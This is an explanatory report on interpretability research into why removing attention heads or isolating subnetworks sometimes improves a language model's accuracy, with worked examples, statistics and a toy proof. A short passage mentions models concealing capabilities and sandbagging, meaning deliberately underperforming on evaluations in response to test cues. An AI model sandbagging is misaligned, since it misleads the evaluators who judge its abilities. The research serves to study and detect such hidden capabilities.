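# When a neural network suppresses a capability it already has

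## How a network's parts combine into an answer, and what removing one shows

*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) reports that switching off at most three attention heads, which are small units inside a language model, raised SmolLM3's accuracy on arithmetic questions from 70.4% to 83.5% without further training. Results like this suggest that a trained neural network can have an ability that other parts of the network suppress. However, the term "suppression" covers several different mechanisms, and some of the results may not involve suppression at all. This matters for AI safety because, if suppression is common, a test of the whole model can understate what the model is able to do, and safety training may hide a dangerous ability without removing it.

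### From text to scores

A language model is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that, across a huge amount of text, the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

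Most current language models are transformers, a design described in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024). A transformer turns each token of the input into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier position and brings over a transformed version of the vector there, scaled by that weight. An MLP processes each position separately. Each of its many neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response.

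Each component adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a component adds stays there unless a later component adds the opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, reading a piece of information and writing its negative, perhaps to free up room. So one component may cancel another's output as part of a transformer's normal operation.

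At the end, a matrix turns the final vector into one raw score per possible token, the logit. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between their logits:

P(a) / P(b) = e^(logit of a − logit of b)

Because the matrix acts on a sum, the sum carries over to the scores. Each logit is the contribution of every head, plus that of every MLP layer, plus that of the original input. (A rescaling step just before the end complicates this slightly. The shares add up exactly only if one holds the scale fixed.)

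### One sentence and a toy sum

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, using a task they named indirect object identification. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 examples, it scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. A lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

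The mechanism they traced has three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others pass this on and steer attention away from "John". A last group, the name movers, copies the name that remains. Two more heads lower the right name's score, an oddity that a later section covers.

A made-up network with three components shows why removing one could help. Component A raises the score of the name that comes first in the sentence. Component B slightly raises the score of the name that appears only once. Component C lowers the score of the name that comes first. The table shows how many logits each component adds to the correct answer's lead when John gives the drink and when Mary does.

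| | John gives the drink (answer: Mary) | Mary gives the drink (answer: John) |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Component B | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Component C | −4.0 | +4.0 |
| Whole network | −0.5 (wrong) | +1.5 (right) |
| Without C | +3.5 (right) | −2.5 (wrong) |

When John gives the drink, the network is wrong by 0.5 with C and right by 3.5 without it. When Mary gives the drink, C prevents an error. On an even mixture of the two sentences, accuracy is therefore 50% with or without C. Someone who tested only sentences in which John gives the drink would see accuracy rise from 0% to 100% when C was removed, and might well conclude that C had been hiding the answer. If the training text had contained mostly sentences in which the first person gives the drink, C would have reduced the network's errors on that text, which could explain why training produced it.

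The sum also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of how much a component contributes. A component that contributed −0.6 instead of −4.0 could still turn a right answer into a wrong one if the rest of the network favored the right answer by only 0.5. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mostly prefer to measure the gap between logits. Probabilities have a related problem, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

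The toy example leaves out that real components read the residual stream as well as write to it, so removing one changes what later ones compute. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, the right name's lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Removing a component therefore doesn't just subtract its own contribution. If the right answer's lead grows after a removal, the gain can likewise come from how later components respond to the changed stream.

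### What to put in a component's place

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a set of texts, and resample ablation with the component's output on one other text. Resample ablation is a form of activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates by running the model on "The Colosseum is in", swapping in an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

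Replacing a component's output with zeros deletes everything in it, including any constant part that later components may depend on, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which remove the information about who is who but keep the information that a name should come next. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zeros are appropriate if the researcher wants to include the components that decide a name comes next, and averages if the researcher takes that decision as given.

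Zero ablation of component C in the sentence where John gives the drink raises the lead to +3.5. Replacing C's output with its average over sentences with many different names has about the same effect, because that average lowers Mary's score no more than John's. Resampling C's output from the sentence where Mary gives the drink changes nothing, because Mary comes first there too and C's output is the same. The network still errs by 0.5, so a researcher who ran only that experiment would report that C has no effect.

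Experimental results also depend on the method. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that groups of components had a small advantage on the band of inputs from which the researchers had extracted them. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation, and it disappeared under zero ablation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting activations push a model outside its normal range of operation, where its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it usually works.

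### Removing a few components or keeping only a few

An experimenter can remove a few of a network's components, or keep only a few, called a subnetwork, and remove the rest. Removing components tests whether they are necessary for a behaviour, and isolating them tests whether they are sufficient. Chang and Bergen (2025) stress this distinction in *Bigram Subnetworks*. The two tests give different results when a network has spare components that can do the same job. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes removing five induction heads from several models. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and look at what followed it. Removing them eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the measured gain from this ability.

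Removal experiments also need a comparison, because removing any large set of components does some damage. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) also removed random sets of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers, and counted only the damage beyond what those caused. With one of their two methods for finding important components, removing a task's own set lowered accuracy only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' sets. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. Many of these components seem to matter for tasks in general, which is a reason to check other tasks before concluding that a component specifically does arithmetic or blocks it.

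A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers propose as the explanation of how a model does one task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the indirect object task has 26 heads. With the other heads ablated it reached 87% of the full model's average lead. That percentage measures faithfulness, or how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the model's. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a set of standard tests for such methods, define it as

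f = (circuit − empty) / (full model − empty)

where each term is a logit gap and "empty" is the model with every component ablated. A perfect match gives 1. In the toy network, when Mary gives the drink, B and C alone lead by 4.5 against 1.5 for the whole, so f is 3. When John gives the drink, A and B lead by 3.5 against −0.5, and f is −7, a number that means very little. Ratios behave badly when the full model's lead is close to zero, and Miller and colleagues found single sentences on which the indirect object circuit scored tens of thousands of percent. They also got a median well above 100% by cutting the connections between components in place of the components themselves.

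Whether a score of 3 is better than a score of 1, which matches the full model, depends on the goal. Mueller and colleagues say that researchers had been using one word for two goals, so they split the measure in two. One version rewards a circuit for doing the task well, and the other rewards it for staying close to 1. By the second standard, a subnetwork that beats the full model explains that model poorly, because it leaves out whatever was holding the score down. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, because a researcher who finds half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to have explained everything. A high score for an isolated subnetwork can also reflect either spare copies of an ability or the removal of interfering heads, as *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) notes of its own zero-ablation results.

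Researchers can train a mask instead of picking components by hand. A mask is a list of on/off switches for the components or weights of a frozen network. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), each switch can only keep or delete a weight, because rescaling weights could change what the network computes, and a penalty keeps the switch off unless the task needs that weight. Even with this restriction, training a mask is a powerful form of training and can supply an ability the network lacked. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a network with random, untrained weights and a well-chosen mask recognised handwritten digits with 80% accuracy, where chance is 10%.

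A sensible control is to run the same search on a network whose weights have been reset, because only the gap between the two results is evidence about what the trained network had learned. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) reports this comparison for the language model BERT. On one task, masks on the trained model reached 93.39% accuracy and masks on a completely reset model reached 71.53%. On another task, the figures were 87.94% and 30.83%.

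### Reading the network part-way

Researchers can also study a network with two tools that don't remove anything. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but it can be present without the model using it. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives the model's provisional answer at that point. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) credits the method to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. If the toy components ran in the order A, B, C, the lens would show Mary ahead by 3.0, then ahead by 3.5, then behind by 0.5. This reading assumes that the middle of the network encodes answers much as the end does, and it does not show what C is for.

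A model expresses a capability when its normal output shows it. It can have a capability without expressing it, if what it learned in training is enough to produce the behaviour when it is run some other way. For example, Chang and Bergen trained masks to find subnetworks that predict the next token from the current token alone, a crude method that language models learn early in training and later move away from. In Pythia 1B, a model with a billion parameters, the full model's output had a correlation of 0.632 with such predictions, while the best subnetwork's had a correlation of 0.987. During training, the subnetworks kept getting better at matching these predictions for more than two thousand steps after the full model had begun to move away from them. Masks on randomly initialised networks matched the predictions less well, so the search for masks does not seem to explain the whole result.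 The full model is still the better predictor of text, so it loses nothing by no longer expressing this capability.

### Possible explanations of a gain

Researchers can be certain that an ablation changed a neural network's answer, because they can measure and set every variable in the network exactly. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, nobody can do this with a brain or an economy. It is harder to establish why the answer changed.

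The simplest possible explanation is interference between tasks. Training shapes one set of weights for many tasks, and a component that helps with translation, for example, may also make the network's answers to addition problems worse. If so, removing it should improve addition and worsen translation.

The component may instead be useful in general but wrong on the examples being studied. Lowering scores often improves predictions. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads, in a model that fills in number grids, that lower the score of any digit already present in a given row, column or box. If suppression is useful on average, ablating the component should improve some selected examples but make predictions worse over ordinary text.

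In gating, the component that does the task works, but the rest of the network controls when its output takes effect. The heads that steer GPT-2's name movers away from "John" are a small example. If they steered wrongly, the name movers would copy the wrong name even though their ability to copy was intact. Rewording the prompt should then bring back the right answer without any ablation.

A model can also conceal a capability, either because of its training or as a strategy. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and the knowledge behind a refused answer may survive that training. A model may also perform below its ability on an evaluation, whether or not it was instructed to, which researchers call sandbagging. The sign of concealment is a gap between ability and performance that depends on the topic, or on cues that a test is under way, rather than on the difficulty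 of the question.

The gain may also be an artefact of the test. The ablation may have pushed the network into a state it never normally enters, the mask may have supplied the ability, or the researchers may have tried hundreds of heads and reported one that helped by chance. A real effect should hold up on questions not used in the search and under another type of ablation, and it should be larger than the gain from removing random components of the same kind.

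## Removing a few components can improve a task

### Early results on attention heads

Researchers first reported that removing heads could help when they were studying how many heads a transformer needs. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) took a model that translates English into French and zeroed, one at a time, the 96 heads in the part that reads the English sentence. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing any one of 88 heads made no statistically significant difference. Four heads made the translations significantly worse when removed, and four made them significantly but only slightly better, by at most 0.24 points. With 96 tests at a 1% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one false positive, so it probably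 doesn't explain all four improvements.

*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) reports larger gains in copies of BERT trained further on seven tasks. The researchers disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token instead of zeroing it, so it still passed on an average of the whole input. Disabling the best single head raised the score by 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the task. Disabling the entire first layer of heads raised it by 3.2 points on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These are the best results among 144 heads or 12 layers, and the paper doesn't describe checking them on separate questions, so some of the gain is probably luck. On two tasks, disabling a random head also helped on average, which suggests a problem with the further-trained model as a whole rather than a few harmful heads.

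Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, tested for interference directly. Beyond some point, a model of fixed size gets worse at each language as it learns more of them, and Held and Yang suspected heads that serve one language and add noise in the others. They took XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, and trained it further, in English only, to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They then estimated each head's Shapley value in 15 languages. This quantity, which comes from game theory, is the average change in accuracy from adding the head, over many random choices of the other heads already present:

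φ(h) = average over sets S of [accuracy(S with h) − accuracy(S)]

A negative value means the head hurts task performance on average. To prune many heads, Michel and colleagues had ranked them by a score that did not include the direction of a head's effect, so it could not separate harmful heads from useful ones.

For each language, Held and Yang removed the four to nine heads with reliably negative values. They estimated the values on 512 examples and measured accuracy on about 5,000 others. Accuracy rose in all 15 languages, by 1.59 points on average, and the rise was statistically significant in 12. Removing the same number of random heads lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili, so the gain depended on which heads they removed.

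The fifth head of the sixth layer helped in Swahili but did harm in the other 14 languages, much as we would expect from interference. In one Swahili example, it linked two forms of the verb "to live". But the trade-off was very small in practice. When Held and Yang removed the heads they had chosen for English, including this one, accuracy in Swahili fell by only 0.1 points.

Their most striking result came from a second task, labelling parts of speech, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads raised it to 55.3%, so about two fifths of the gain did not require finding the harmful heads.

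### A search across three models and four tasks

Nguyen and colleagues, whose arithmetic result opened this report, asked whether a model has a small set of heads whose removal improves its performance on a given task without further training. They call this question capability enhancement localization, and they searched for such heads without assuming any particular source of interference.

The experiments used three models with about three billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has 672 attention heads, and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3 have 576 each. The four tasks were Arithmetic (short calculations), BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) and MBPP (writing short Python programs).

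For each model and task, the researchers search in two stages. They first zero each head in turn, measure accuracy on a discovery set of questions, and keep the ten heads whose removal raises accuracy most. They then try all 175 sets of one, two or three of those heads and pick the set with the largest gain. If two sets tie, they prefer the one that turns fewer of the intact model's correct answers wrong. After fixing the choice, they measure accuracy once more on test questions not used in the search.

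This design removes the main weakness of the 2019 BERT experiments, because luck on the discovery questions does not carry over to new ones. Each discovery set had 2,000 questions, except the one for MBPP, which had 374. The test sets had 1,000 questions for Arithmetic, 3,270 for BoolQ, 10,042 for HellaSwag and 500 for MBPP.

Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations. The last two columns of the table follow from the accuracies and the sizes of the test sets.

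| Model | Task | Accuracy before and after | Gain (points) | Extra right answers | Standard error of gain, if runs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Arithmetic | 70.40% → 83.50% | 13.10 | 131 | 1.9 |
| SmolLM3 | BoolQ | 82.57% → 84.92% | 2.35 | 77 | 0.9 |
| SmolLM3 | HellaSwag | 75.75% → 77.05% | 1.29 | 130 | 0.6 |
| SmolLM3 | MBPP | 50.40% → 52.00% | 1.60 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | Arithmetic | 89.50% → 90.90% | 1.40 | 14 | 1.3 |
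| Qwen2.5 | BoolQ | 80.21% → 82.35% | 2.14 | 70 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | HellaSwag | 75.02% → 76.66% | 1.63 | 164 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | MBPP | 60.40% → 62.20% | 1.80 | 9 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2 | Arithmetic | 68.00% → 74.30% | 6.30 | 63 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | BoolQ | 78.72% → 81.25% | 2.54 | 83 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2 | HellaSwag | 71.64% → 73.78% | 2.14 | 215 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.2 | MBPP | 47.80% → 53.00% | 5.20 | 26 | 3.2 |

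### Could the small gains be chance?

SmolLM3's gain on MBPP is eight programs out of 500. Nguyen and colleagues report no error bars, so readers have to work out for themselves whether a gain of that size could be noise.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the researchers drew a fresh set of questions of the same size. For accuracy p on n questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the example of a model with 50% accuracy on a 164-problem programming test, where the standard error is 4 points. With 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points for one score and about 3.2 for the difference between two independent scores. A common rule of thumb is that a difference should be at least about twice its standard error to be taken seriously. Eight of the twelve gains meet this threshold, and the exceptions are the three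 on MBPP and Qwen's on Arithmetic.

This test is probably too strict because it treats the two runs as independent, when the intact and ablated models answer the same questions and presumably agree on most of them. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason. The result then depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If removing the heads fixed ten programs and broke two, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. If it fixed 30 and broke 22, the net gain would still be eight, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Nguyen and colleagues count broken answers during their search but don't report the counts for the test sets, so readers can't tell which case applies.

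All twelve results were positive. If removing the chosen heads had no real effect and the results were independent, this would happen about once in 4,000 tries. At least some of the effects are therefore almost certainly real, and SmolLM3's arithmetic is the clearest case. The MBPP gains for SmolLM3 and Qwen are weak evidence on their own.

Even a real gain might depend little on which heads were removed. Nguyen and colleagues report no comparison with random heads, although *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), related work on hidden capabilities discussed in a later section, includes one. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison, using random sets of five heads removed from Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model. Arithmetic accuracy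 changed by an average of +0.93 points, with a standard deviation of 3.90, so Qwen's gain of 1.40 would be unremarkable there, while SmolLM3's gain of 13.10 would stand out. On BoolQ and HellaSwag, random removals lowered scores by an average of 0.53 and 0.78 points and varied little, so even gains of one or two points on those tasks look specific to the chosen heads.

Bair and colleagues mainly looked for the opposite kind of head, one that a task depends on. Removing five such heads from the same model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, by about 41 points, and lowered scores on general language tests by about one point. Heads they had found with one set of math questions also mattered for another set. Nguyen and colleagues don't report such a check. Their discovery and test questions for Arithmetic came from the same pool, so it is unclear whether removing the heads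 they found would also improve SmolLM3's performance on other math problems. They also ran SmolLM3 in a mode where it answers without first writing out its reasoning, and the gain could be smaller if it reasoned first. They used only zero ablation, so it is unclear whether another type of ablation would produce the same gains.

### Removing more heads makes a code model collapse

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, found a similar effect with a different method. They tested StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, on filling gaps in Java programs. They first trained a separate network to recognise patterns in where each head directs its attention, then trained a classifier to predict from those patterns whether the model's next token would be right. The classifier was correct 55% to 70% of the time, depending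 on the task. They used it to rank the heads by their patterns, from most predictive of a right answer to most predictive of a wrong one.

Zeroing a few heads from either end of the ranking improved the results. The biggest gain came when the largest model predicted the end of a line of code, where it got 271 more answers right out of 2,000, an increase of 13.6 percentage points. Surprisingly, removing heads whose patterns accompany right answers also helped. A head's pattern can evidently be a good predictor of the model's success even if the head doesn't contribute to it.

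Katzy and colleagues measured the 13.6-point gain on 1,000 predictions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong, so it is not a gain in ordinary accuracy. Suppose that zeroing the heads fixed 400 of the wrong predictions and broke 129 of the right ones, for a net gain of 271. On ordinary code where the model is right 80% of the time, the same rates would fix 8.0% of all predictions and break 10.3%, so accuracy would fall by 2.3 points. If zeroing the heads instead fixed 271 and broke none, accuracy would rise by 5.4 points. A test set with more failures than normal use makes any intervention that changes answers look better than it is.

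When Katzy and colleagues zeroed more heads from the ends of the ranking, performance collapsed. In the smallest model, every answer on text strings was wrong after they had zeroed 100 heads from the "wrong" end or 200 from the "right" end. Performance declined gradually when they zeroed random heads or heads from the middle of the ranking.

Katzy and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits that can do the same task and compete for the model's resources. Removing a few heads would let one circuit win, and removing many would eventually disable the last one. They say this needs more research, and their experiment doesn't identify any of the circuits. The collapse may also have a simpler explanation. Bair and colleagues found a few heads, mostly in the first two layers, that nearly everything depends on. Removing just one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered mathematical accuracy by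 81 points and programming accuracy by 63, and left the model repeating itself. A large enough set of removed heads may include some of these, and then the collapse wouldn't be evidence of competition over a particular task.

### How training on two tasks can produce a harmful head

Nguyen and colleagues propose a different explanation and prove that it works in a very small model. Let U, V and W be three independent coin flips, each worth +1 or −1, and let a, b and c be fixed positive numbers. The model learns two tasks at once:

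- Task A: the input is (U, V, 0) and the right output is bV.
- Task B: the input is (U, 0, W) and the right output is aU + cW.

The model should ignore U in task A and use it in task B. The model has one layer with three attention heads, simplified so that its output is a weighted sum of the three inputs:

output = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

In task A the error is w₀U + (w₁ − b)V. Squaring this gives w₀² + (w₁ − b)² plus a term containing the product UV, which is +1 as often as −1 and so averages to zero. The same reasoning works for task B. The average squared errors are therefore

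error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training minimises the average of the two. Setting w₁ = b and w₂ = c makes the second term of each line zero, and no conflict arises over those weights. The tasks disagree only about w₀, which A needs to be 0 and B needs to be a. What remains to minimise is

½[w₀² + (w₀ − a)²]

Its slope is w₀ + (w₀ − a), which is zero when w₀ = a/2. The model does best on the two tasks combined when it gives U half the weight that B needs, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each.

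Suppose a = 2 and one head carries only the weight on U. Removing that head sets w₀ to 0.

| | Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Without the head that carries U | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the head that carries U makes the model perfect at task A but doubles its average error. The model already had what it needed for task A, since w₁ had the right value, and the head was making the answer worse. Someone who tested only task A could fairly say that the head suppressed an ability the model had. But the head is not a mistake, because no other weights would give this model a lower average error than the original ones.

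### Why one head ends up carrying the conflict

The derivation assumes that a single head carries the weight on U. The training objective doesn't require this, because it depends only on the total weights. If each of the three heads carried a third of every weight, the model would produce exactly the same outputs. With a = 2 and b = 3, removing one head would then lower the weight on U from 1 to 2/3 and the weight on V from 3 to 2. The error on task A would rise to (2/3)² + 1², or about 1.44, up from 1 before the removal.

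The first of two main theorems shows that training concentrates each weight in one head if the model starts from small random values. A head's contribution to a given weight is essentially a product of four trainable numbers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each number at a rate proportional to the product of the other three, so growth is extremely slow while all four are small and speeds up sharply as they get larger. Random differences at the start therefore put one head ahead, and it grows to supply nearly the whole weight while the others have barely changed. The error that drove the growth is then gone, so nothing drives the other heads to grow. If the starting values have typical size α, the other heads' contributions stay below a constant times α⁴.

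Each head is equally likely to win each of the three weights. The second theorem covers the case where the head that wins U wins neither V nor W, which has probability (2/3)² = 4/9. Removing that head then has the effects shown in the table, up to a tiny error. The probability that removing it helps Task A is higher, at 2/3, because Task A doesn't use W and the head only has to not win V. If the head wins U and W but not V, removing it helps Task A just as much and hurts Task B even more.

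The simple derivation shows that harmful heads are possible but leaves open whether they arise in training. The theorems show that in this model they do, through ordinary gradient descent, in a network that reaches the best possible joint result.

### How far the explanation reaches

Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this mechanism explains the gains in SmolLM3, Qwen and Llama. Their small model receives its three features ready-made and cannot combine them. This second restriction matters a great deal, because it creates the conflict. The inputs themselves show which task is under way: W is 0 in task A and never 0 in task B. A model that could multiply its inputs could compute

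output = aUW² + bV + cW

which is exactly right on both tasks. In task A, W² is 0 and switches U off. In task B, W² is 1 and lets U through. This is gating, and real transformers can do it, because what a head attends to depends on the rest of the text. A language model can usually see whether it faces a sum or a passage of French. The mechanism should therefore matter most where a model cannot tell two tasks apart, or where training has not taught it to treat them differently.

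Like any explanation based on interference, this one makes a testable prediction that removing the heads will make something else worse. Nguyen and colleagues don't report how SmolLM3 does on the other three tasks without its arithmetic heads. Even those results might not reveal the harm, since a head could serve an ability that none of the tasks measures. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small. Removing about 61% of its heads improved its predictions of Wikipedia text, the benchmark used to choose which heads to remove. But the number of memorised passages it reproduced word for word fell from 5,590 to 315, a loss the benchmark did not measure. Random removal sometimes reduced memorisation just as much, so the result does not show that the chosen heads were specialised for memorising.

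A thorough search might also find that removing a head harms no other task. Training a real language model stops well short of a guaranteed optimum, and it may leave some heads that do nothing useful. Other parts of a network can be dispensable too. Sharma, Ash and Misra found in *The Truth is in There* (2023) that simplifying some weight matrices often improves a language model, as a later section discusses. A head with no use would be a flaw that developers could permanently delete. But a head like the one that carries U is part of a compromise, and removing it helps only someone who cares about task A more than task B.

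## Isolated subnetworks that outperform the whole model

Nguyen and colleagues left more than 99% of SmolLM3's attention heads in place. Other researchers report a stronger result, that after they ablate a large part of a network, the remaining subnetwork does a task better than the full model. One possible explanation is that part of the network contains the complete ability and the rest interferes with it. But ablating half of a network changes many things at once, and most of the reported cases have a less interesting explanation.

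### Formulas that the full model missed

Symbolic regression is the task of finding a formula that produces a given table of numbers. In *Explaining the Explainer*, van Breda and Acar (2026) looked for circuits inside NeSymReS, a transformer trained for this task on 100 million equations. Its encoder reads the table, and its decoder writes the formula one symbol at a time from a vocabulary of about 20.

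For each of eight operations, such as sine or logarithm, they searched for the encoder components that the model needs in order to write it. Their search tries a batch of masks over heads and MLP layers, scores each mask, and draws the next batch from around the best ones. It minimises

number of components kept + 100 × shortfall in accuracy

where the shortfall is how far the circuit falls below a required accuracy. The search produced 28 circuits, of which 13 met the researchers' criteria for a correct circuit. They are not small, as each contains between 40% and 78% of the model.

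Van Breda and Acar then collected 100 equations for which the full model's three best guesses did not include the right operation. When they ablated everything outside a circuit, the circuit's three best guesses included the right operation in 0% to 23.2% of these cases, depending on the circuit. They conclude from this that the circuits are more specialised than the full model and less disrupted by unrelated computation.

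The full model scored zero on this sample by construction, so no circuit could do worse, and any subnetwork that gives different answers will get some right. Three symbols drawn at random from 20 would include the right one 15% of the time, so a score of 23.2% is much less impressive than it first appears.

The same paper also tested the circuits on 400 other equations, for which the full model always had the right operation in its top three. Several circuits did too, but one of the circuits for exponentials reached only 73%, and one for tangents only 71%. As with Katzy and colleagues' code models, the effect on overall accuracy depends on how often the full model fails in ordinary use. The paper's criteria allow a circuit to lose 10 percentage points. A circuit that fixed 23.2% of the full model's failures and broke 10% of its successes would improve overall accuracy only if the full model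 failed on more than about 30% of equations.

A second problem is that every test equation contains the operation in question. A circuit that always predicted "logarithm", whatever numbers were in the table, would score 100% on equations with logarithms. One of the logarithm circuits looks a little like this. It never ranked the logarithm first, but ranked it in the top two for 96% of equations and in the top three for all of them. A nearly fixed ranking that didn't depend on the table would produce the same pattern.

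When the researchers replaced the output of every encoder component with its average over equations that used other operations, the model still ranked multiplication in its top three for every equation. They attribute this to how common multiplication is in the training data. Testing the logarithm circuit on equations without a logarithm would show whether it detects logarithms or predicts them regardless of the input.

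### An ablation that gives away the answer

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small also seems to beat the full model on some sentences. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried sentences on which the circuit's method, copying the name that is not repeated, should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last clause of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", so that both names appear twice. A second variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" appears three times.

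| Sentence | Full model's lead for the right name (logits) | Circuit's lead | Circuit ÷ full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" appears twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" appears three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The ratio rises because the full model's lead falls by almost two thirds from the first row to the last, while the circuit's lead stays about the same. It is still strange that the circuit does so well, since a method that discards repeated names has nothing left to copy when both names repeat.

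Nainani and colleagues traced the result to the ablation and named the effect "S2 hacking". S2 stands for the second mention of the subject, which here is the second "John". It works as follows:

1. Wang and colleagues' circuit specifies positions in the sentence as well as heads. The heads that detect repeated names belong to the circuit only at the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original sentences.
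2. To run the circuit alone on a new sentence, the researchers replace everything outside it with averages. This includes whatever the same heads compute at the second "Mary".
3. The next group of heads therefore receives a signal that "John" is a repeat and no signal that "Mary" is one.
4. These heads steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy "Mary".

In the full model, both signals get through, and one of the steering heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, that head attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

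When the researchers put back ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary", the circuit's lead fell from 2.722 to 1.621, below the full model's lead. For the sentences with three Marys, putting back twenty connections cut the lead from 3.174 to 0.974.

Those connections do lower the right name's score, so one could still call them interference. But the circuit avoids the harm only because the researchers chose which repeat it could register, on sentences where that repeat was always the wrong answer. If they had kept the connections from the second "Mary" and cut those from the second "John", the circuit would presumably have answered "John". The full model has to determine which repeat to ignore. It seems to rely partly on a crude cue, the order of the names, because it does better when the right name comes first in the sentence.

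### A protein circuit that answers in the wrong places

ESM2-8M is a small, six-layer language model for proteins that fills in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Cells begin nearly every protein with the amino acid methionine, and the model has learned this. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) hid the first amino acid of 63 sequences, many of them shuffled proteins or random strings. Methionine was the model's top prediction for 57 of the 63.

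The six exceptions were all chains of one amino acid repeated many times. To see why, the researchers hid the first unit in chains of another amino acid, alanine, and gradually lengthened the chains. Alanine's score rose with the length of the chain while methionine's stayed about the same, and alanine overtook it after nine or ten units. They also took the output of the head that writes the methionine signal from sequences where methionine won and inserted it into the repetitive chains, but methionine still lost. So a prediction can lose even when no component lowers its score, because other components raise the score of a different prediction.

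Jedryszek and Crook then isolated a minimal circuit for predicting methionine, which predicted it more strongly than the full model at the first position. But when they hid an amino acid further along, the circuit predicted methionine there 41% of the time, compared with 0% for the full model.

Even at the first position, a stronger prediction of methionine isn't always more accurate. Cells often remove the initial methionine after making a protein, so many proteins in databases start with another amino acid. In a test on 500 of these proteins, the full model wrongly predicted methionine for most of them. A circuit with a stronger preference for methionine would probably be wrong at least as often.

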